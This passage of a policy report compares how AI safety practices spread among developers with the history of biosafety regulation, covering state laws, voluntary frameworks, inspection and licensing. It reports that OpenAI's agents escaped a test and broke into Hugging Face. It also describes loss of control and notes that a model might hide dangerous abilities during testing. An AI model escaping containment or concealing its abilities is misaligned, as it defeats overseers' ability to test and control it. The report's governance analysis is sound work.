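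Unlike the state safety laws, lawsuits can hold a company liable for careless conduct however little computation it uses or revenue it earns. But they usually come after the damage, and it would be difficult to prove that a foreign developer was responsible for a crime committed with a copy of its model that someone else had altered. The suit is less than three weeks old, and no later developer has publicly changed its practices because of it.

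Customers could demand better safeguards, but many currently favour low prices and models they can adapt. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. OpenRouter's users are mainly software developers, so hospitals and banks may choose differently. Still, its figures show that an AI developer can attract a lot of business without publishing thorough safety tests.

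### Shared research and industry bodies

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Meta and the leading American companies. The contributors agreed on research topics but did not promise to adopt any safeguard.

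Some of the topics would help later developers directly. For open-weight models, the priorities include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove. Another priority is retraining a model for harmful purposes before releasing it, to see the worst that someone else could do with it.

A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. A newcomer can follow these principles without repeating the leading developers' research.

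Moonshot AI began filtering cyber-related training data within months of the meeting, but there is no evidence that the consensus influenced this decision. The list of contributors includes nobody from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral or xAI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

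The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large US developers share safety practices, has no Chinese members and cannot compel any developer to join. China's AI Safety Commitments cover more of the Chinese companies but are also voluntary.

### The US–China dialogue

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

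An incident channel could help companies learn from each other's failures sooner. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test, American companies could check whether their own tests had the same weakness. But the two governments have not published rules on what they must report, and neither has said whether companies will receive the warnings. The talks have not yet led to any requirements for developers.

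### Competition and official resistance

Every safeguard that delays a release gives rivals time to catch up. This pressure especially affects later developers, because many of them compete by offering nearly the same ability soon after the leader at a lower price. The leaders are under this pressure too, and some have weakened their promises to pause because of it.

Companies can cite national rivalry to argue against regulation. The US government wants to stay ahead of China and, according to CSIS, has opposed state AI laws since 2025. The government's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal money for states with burdensome AI rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such rules in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

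Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April softened this position slightly. Officials considered requiring a review before companies release the most capable models, but the order that followed in June made the review voluntary, so later developers can decline it.

Investors and trade groups have also resisted state legislation. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that the US Constitution limits the costs one state may impose on companies elsewhere, and that proposals in California and New York risked going too far. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, but the legal question is real. Two technology and business groups opposed SB 53 outright, while Anthropic supported it, according to the California State Assembly.

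Companies also fairly complain that they must follow several sets of rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states have tried to reduce this problem by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard for some duties. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September. If it overrides the state laws without requiring audits itself, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit takes place in 2028.

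## How far does the laboratory record apply to AI?

Six patterns in the laboratory record can serve as predictions about AI. The table compares each one with the AI evidence up to early December 2026.

| Prediction | Laboratory evidence | Mark for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules spread sooner than checked practice | Most countries with BSL-4 laboratories have biosafety laws, but outsiders can rarely see whether laboratories follow them | Borne out |
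| Rules cover the newest kind of risk last | Of 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety, 12 on biosecurity and one on dual-use research | Borne out |
| The strength of the home government predicts practice better than late arrival does | Quality of government accounts for more of the variation in biorisk scores | Contradicted so far |
| Binding inspection tends to follow an accident | China, Singapore and Taiwan acted after SARS escapes | Untested |
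| Voluntary standards spread slowly | Few laboratories use ISO 35001, published in 2019 | Borne out |
| Officials cannot count the entrants | None of 12 US agencies tracked the number of high-containment laboratories | Contradicted for developers, borne out for copies of models |

Anyone who draws up such a list in 2026 already knows most of the AI evidence, so a match is weaker support than a correct forecast would have been.

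### Written rules and outside checks

CIDRAP's *Federal report* notes that nine of the ten G20 members in GAO's comparison have biosafety guidance with key features similar to the American programme's. GAO did not check whether laboratories follow the guidance.

AI developers are in a similar position. At least 13 have published a safety framework, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which makes the testers less independent. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

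Both fields have exceptions in which checks came before rules. Taiwan inspected its new laboratories before it had binding rules, and government testers examined Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 although neither developer was known to have a public framework. This is possible for open-weight models because outsiders can test them without the developer's help.

### Why loss of control comes last

In AI, the counterpart of dual-use research is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The institute grades companies' plans for this under "existential safety", the weakest of the six areas in its index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe open research questions instead of measures against loss of control. Most frameworks also scored near zero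 on looking for risks not yet identified.

Safety practices for autonomous behaviour may not lag because the risk is new. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), frameworks mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic's first policy already mentioned autonomy in 2023. Developers recognised the risk early but did not know how to address it. This affects the forecast because rules on a new risk usually catch up with time, while a hard technical problem may stay unsolved however familiar it becomes.

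### Home government and late arrival

In King's College London's figures, its combined ranking of governance and stability accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in biorisk scores across the 27 countries. Whether a country already had a working BSL-4 laboratory accounts for about 14 percent. Without the five lowest scorers, these figures fall to about 12 and 1 percent, so governance and stability still predict the scores better than having a laboratory does, but only weakly.

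The AI Safety Index shows the opposite of the laboratory record. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all scored above the six later developers. Scores varied widely under the same home government, with US companies ranging from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI. One company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade. Mistral finished last even though it is based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law.

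Nine companies are a small sample, and the leaders also have more money and staff than most of the others. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's score is weak evidence of how well enforcement works. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety, which is some evidence that government matters.

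Governments' written rules on AI may also be growing more alike. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and China's 2025 safety guidance both name help with weapons of mass destruction as a risk. If enforcement then differs between the two countries, the quality of government could start to matter more than it does now.

### Has an AI accident led to inspection?

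In *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (2023), Rose Hadshar reviewed biosafety rules for about 40 hours and concluded that they were largely reactions to accidents, attacks and epidemics. Hadshar estimated a 70 percent chance that this conclusion would still hold after another 40 hours of work. Hadshar found no accident that had directly caused a particular standard, but the Chinese and Singaporean laws that followed escapes of SARS from laboratories are good candidates.

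The first AI laws were passed without an accident to prompt them. The EU's duties began in 2025 and California's in January 2026. Illinois's law requiring audits also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, since it was in the grading material that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers received on 3 June. But none of the American state laws provides for government inspections of a company or allows inspectors to stop its work, as select-agent inspectors can at a laboratory.

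The break-in did produce proposals for stronger powers:

- **July:** House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- **August:** a congressman sought to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.
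- **September:** OpenAI backed the bill, which would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It also asked Congress for compulsory testing before release, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported.

China took seven months to issue binding rules after its SARS escape. The US Congress passed a law within a year of the anthrax letters, but the detailed rules took effect only in February 2003. Less than five months have passed since the break-in, so it is too early to say whether inspection will follow.

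A warning may sometimes be enough to get lawmakers to act. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a separate bipartisan bill that senators were negotiating in September, reportedly prompted mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

### How fast voluntary standards spread

At least seven of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic took 16 to 18 months to publish a framework, at least twice the usual lag for AI capabilities. That is still faster than the uptake of ISO 35001, which remains little used after seven years.

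Companies also keep some promises better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies did best at labelling AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights from theft. Customers can see labelling, but weight security is expensive and outsiders can't see it.

The history of recombinant DNA shows that voluntary rules can sometimes work well. The 1976 NIH guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding, and critics expected companies to ignore them. Hadshar's *An overview of standards in biosafety and biorisk* cites the biologist Paul Berg, an organiser of the Asilomar meeting, who recalled that industry followed the guidelines more closely than almost any university. Berg thought companies feared that their neighbours would protest and close them down. A similar concern about public reaction may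 explain why AI developers published safety frameworks fastest when a summit made it embarrassing not to have one.

Many of the Asilomar scientists also hoped that voluntary rules would keep Congress from passing a law, and Hadshar thinks this worked. In AI, voluntary rules have partly had the opposite effect, because California took the frameworks that companies had invented for themselves and made them compulsory for large developers.

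### Counting developers and counting copies

Frontier AI developers are much easier to list than high-containment laboratories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so international oversight can concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. Commercial developers also have to announce their models to sell them.

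Officials still can't count everyone who has the capability. They don't know how many people have downloaded GLM-5.3, how many have removed its refusals, or which unreleased models companies are using internally. They know even less about open-weight models than the US government knew about its laboratories in 2007, because laboratories stay in one place.

### How laboratories and AI differ

Five differences affect how well the laboratory record can predict what happens in AI. Four of them suggest longer exposure gaps.

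| Difference | Effect on the predictions | Likely effect on the exposure gap |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory is a building, but people can copy model weights | Makes the holders of a capability harder to count | Longer |
| Laboratory staff are the first victims of an accident, but AI staff usually are not | Weakens the reasons to follow voluntary standards | Longer |
| AI capabilities spread in months, not decades | Makes waiting for an accident more costly | Longer |
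| Containment methods were largely known, but alignment methods are imperfect | Makes it more likely that the newest risk stays uncovered | Longer, for leaders as well |
| Few companies train frontier models | Makes counting and inspection easier | Shorter |

AI models are easier to copy than laboratories. The National Academies note that it takes specialised expertise to design, build, run and maintain a high-containment laboratory. That slowed the spread of laboratories and gave governments time to legislate, but someone who downloads a model skips the equivalent work. Released models also can't be recalled, whereas WHO persuaded 74 laboratories to give up smallpox virus. The physical controls that worked for laboratories therefore apply mainly to the data centres where companies train models, and only until those companies release the weights.

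A careless laboratory worker may be the first to fall ill. The neighbours also have reason to care, since about three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories with known locations are in urban areas, according to King's College London. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, the first victim was another company. AI researchers may fear a catastrophe that would include them, but everyone shares that risk, and it doesn't depend much on how carefully one person works on a given day.

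Legal liability could partly replace this personal reason for care. An engineer who commented on Hadshar's study explained that after an industrial explosion, the chief executive can be blamed if the company ignored a standard, so companies largely police themselves. At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Josh Hawley proposed a similar principle for AI: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Personal danger doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. CDC staff risked their own health when they handled anthrax they wrongly believed was dead.

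Laboratory safety rules could often spread slowly without leaving a gap, because the capability spread slowly too. Japan began BSL-4 work at least 37 years after the United States, so even a law that took 30 years to spread would have arrived in time. AI capabilities spread much faster. Suppose the leading developer adopts a safeguard on the day it reaches a capability, and the safeguard takes 16 to 18 months to spread, as most of the early frameworks did. With a capability lag of four to eight months, a later developer would have the capability without the safeguard for 8 to 14 months.

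The first BSL-4 laboratories used airtight cabinets, filters and suits that engineers understood, and staff could check whether they had killed a bacterium by trying to grow it. Alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, has no equally reliable test. Stelling and colleagues point out that an advanced model, unlike a pathogen, might hide dangerous abilities during testing.

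The exposure-gap formula assumes that the leader eventually adopts an adequate safeguard, at month *d*. If no developer has one, *d* is undefined, and a later developer that copies the leader perfectly is still exposed. In that case, spreading existing practices better can help against misuse, where filters and access controls work reasonably well, but much less against loss of control.

Frequent inspection would be feasible because few companies develop frontier AI. Visiting ten companies every two months would take 60 visits a year, slightly more than the 53 needed to visit every working BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratory once every two years. Two months is also shorter than the usual capability lag, so inspectors could visit each developer at least once before the next one caught up. Finding inspectors who understand the models would be harder than paying for their travel.

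### What others have drawn from biosafety

The most detailed comparison with AI is by IAPS, which studied the US Select Agent Program in 2023 and interviewed three former CDC officials. The programme regulates research on dangerous pathogens, not just products made from them, so IAPS recommends licensing the development of the highest-risk AI models. It also recommends combining fixed checklists, which suit known dangers, with case-by-case risk assessment, as Canada does.

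IAPS considers the programme effective partly because it suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016. That is less than one a year in a programme that had about 300 registered institutions in 2016, and the total doesn't show how many accidents these actions prevented. The figures for restricted experiments are more convincing. Between 2014 and 2021, 20 proposed experiments met the programme's definition of restricted work, and officials refused eight of them because the work could have made disease harder to control. An AI regulator with similar powers could refuse a training run without closing the company.

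A licence requires officials to judge the danger before the work starts, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a model will be able to do. IAPS suggests slowing or pausing development where regulators can't assess the risk. It also doubts that governments can hire enough AI experts, because private salaries are much higher.

*Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a forum post, examines the main US biosafety manual. The manual recommends that a laboratory identify the hazards of a pathogen and of the planned procedure, choose a biosafety level, consult an expert, check that staff are competent and keep reviewing the result. AI developers could follow the same sequence, but the first step would be harder for them. Microbiologists can look up how a known pathogen spreads, while a developer often learns what a new model can do only by testing it. The manual is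 also advisory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no general US biosafety law carries enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program, so copying the American system would leave many developers without binding duties.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that scientists can pause risky work, agree on graded containment and then continue without a documented public health incident. That record is weaker evidence than it looks because recombinant DNA turned out not to be particularly risky, and regulators gradually relaxed the guidelines. The paper also discusses the worry that rivals will free-ride on a careful country's safety research while racing ahead on capabilities. Some free-riding would help safety practices spread, but many later developers don't use the safety research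 that leaders have already published.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, proposes that developers require proof of good biosafety before giving a laboratory access to models with high-risk biological abilities. That would give small laboratories a strong reason to improve their biosafety. But the requirement works only if the developer controls access, so a laboratory could avoid it by downloading an equally capable open-weight model.

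Licensing also faces legal and political objections. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports restricting dangerous models but warns that companies could challenge a licensing law on First Amendment (free-speech) and other grounds. Hadshar was told that the Select Agent Program was feasible partly because the federal government has authority over national security, and an AI law might need a similar basis. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use approval powers to punish companies they dislike. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though any system based on case-by-case judgement leaves some room for abuse.

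### Nuclear power as a rival comparison

Some researchers think nuclear technology is a better guide than biology. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civil nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because a rare accident could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for. Nuclear power has few operators, and their plants are large and visible, like AI data centres.

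Nuclear operators also organized internationally on safety, which BSL-4 laboratories have not done to the same degree after half a century. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members, who include nearly all the world's commercial operators, review one another's plants. However, this example also fits the prediction that strong checks follow an accident.

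*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison with laboratories is useful in the same way. Nobody can repeat the smallpox campaign with downloaded models, which shows why testing has to come before release.

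Peer review may be harder for AI companies to copy than the nuclear example suggests. One study in Hatz's review found that countries share complex nuclear safety technology only when they trust each other, because sharing it can expose sensitive information. A power station in France does not compete for customers with one in Japan, so its engineers lose little by showing visitors around. But Moonshot AI and Anthropic sell to some of the same customers, so each would have good reason to keep the other's engineers out.
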